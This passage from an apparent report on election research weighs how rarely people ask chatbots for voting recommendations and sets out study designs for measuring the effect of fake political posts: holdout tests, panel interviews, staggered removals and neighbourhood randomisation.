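No real voters took part in the study, so it measures advice rather than votes. For the advice to change a vote, a person must ask for it, describe their views, receive a recommendation and choose a party they would not otherwise have chosen. Someone who opposes changing the constitution might have voted Communist without the advice. If the advice led them to switch from the Social Democrats to the Communists, it would matter to both parties' share of seats but would not take a vote from the Liberal Democrats.

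Requests for such advice also seem to be rare, at least in the United States. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent (roughly 25 conversations) asked for a voting recommendation. Japanese voters may behave differently, and the share of conversations asking for recommendations could rise just before a vote. Miyazaki and Hall also cite Velez, Green and Sevi, who found that chatbot voting guides inform young voters with no party affiliation but seldom sway them.

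### Studies that could measure the harm

A platform could measure the effect of suspect posts with a holdout test, hiding the posts from a random set of accounts and leaving other accounts' feeds unchanged. After the election, researchers would ask users in both groups whether they voted, whom they voted for and whether they trusted the count. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference in their answers larger than sampling error would be good evidence that the posts had an effect.

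In a close two-way race, the test would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point change in a candidate's vote share. If only 40 per cent of the people with unchanged feeds saw the posts, a 1-point effect on viewers would average 0.4 points across the group, and each group would need about 245,000 people. Few university surveys reach that many people, though platforms have enough users.

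Holdout tests also raise an ethical problem, because the platform would knowingly leave suspect material in some people's feeds. That is easier to justify for lawful posts the platform would have left up anyway than for a forged confession. The test would also miss part of the effect if people with unchanged feeds forwarded the posts to friends whose feeds the platform had cleaned.

Researchers who lack a platform's help could interview the same volunteers before and after a campaign and, with their consent, record what appeared on their phones. Researchers would then not have to rely on people's faulty memories of what they saw, and the first interview would show whom each person supported before seeing a fake. But people who see more fakes may differ from others in ways the interviews miss, and people who agree to be tracked may not be typical voters.

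Random assignment can solve the first of these problems. During Taiwan's 2020 election, a field experiment encouraged participants to read The China Times, a Beijing-backed news outlet, for several weeks, and combined interviews with records of their web use. Reading it moved participants in China's favour, mainly those who had no party affiliation or were already friendly to Beijing. Although the experiment involved a news outlet rather than AI fakes, it shows that researchers can track exposure during a Taiwanese campaign.

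Good exposure records matter because the same measured effect implies very different persuasive power depending on how many people the message reached. A standard measure, the persuasion rate, divides the change in behaviour by the share of people reached and by the share who would not otherwise have acted that way. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, applies it to donations. If the rhetoric reached its whole potential audience, it persuaded 0.94 per cent of those who would not otherwise have donated. If it reached only a tenth of that audience, the rate was about 9.45 per cent.

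Staggered removals are a compromise for material a platform has already decided to take down. The platform could remove copies in randomly chosen districts on Monday and in the rest on Thursday, with interviews before the first removal and on Wednesday. If support for the fake's target fell by 3 points where the copies had been removed and by 5 where they were still up, the extra exposure probably lowered support by 2 points. The delay would be hard to defend in the last days of a campaign, when the results would be most useful.

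Removal speeds already vary, but not at random. In South Korea, for example, domestic platforms delete illegal election posts faster than foreign ones. Comparing voters on Naver with voters on Facebook would not isolate the effect of the delay, because the two platforms have different users and different posts.

All of these studies depend on people reporting their votes honestly, since ballots are secret. In Taiwan, where officials count votes at each polling station, researchers could avoid this problem by assigning messages to whole neighbourhoods at random and comparing the official results. They would need to know which accounts belonged to voters in each neighbourhood, and messages forwarded between neighbourhoods would make the comparison less accurate.
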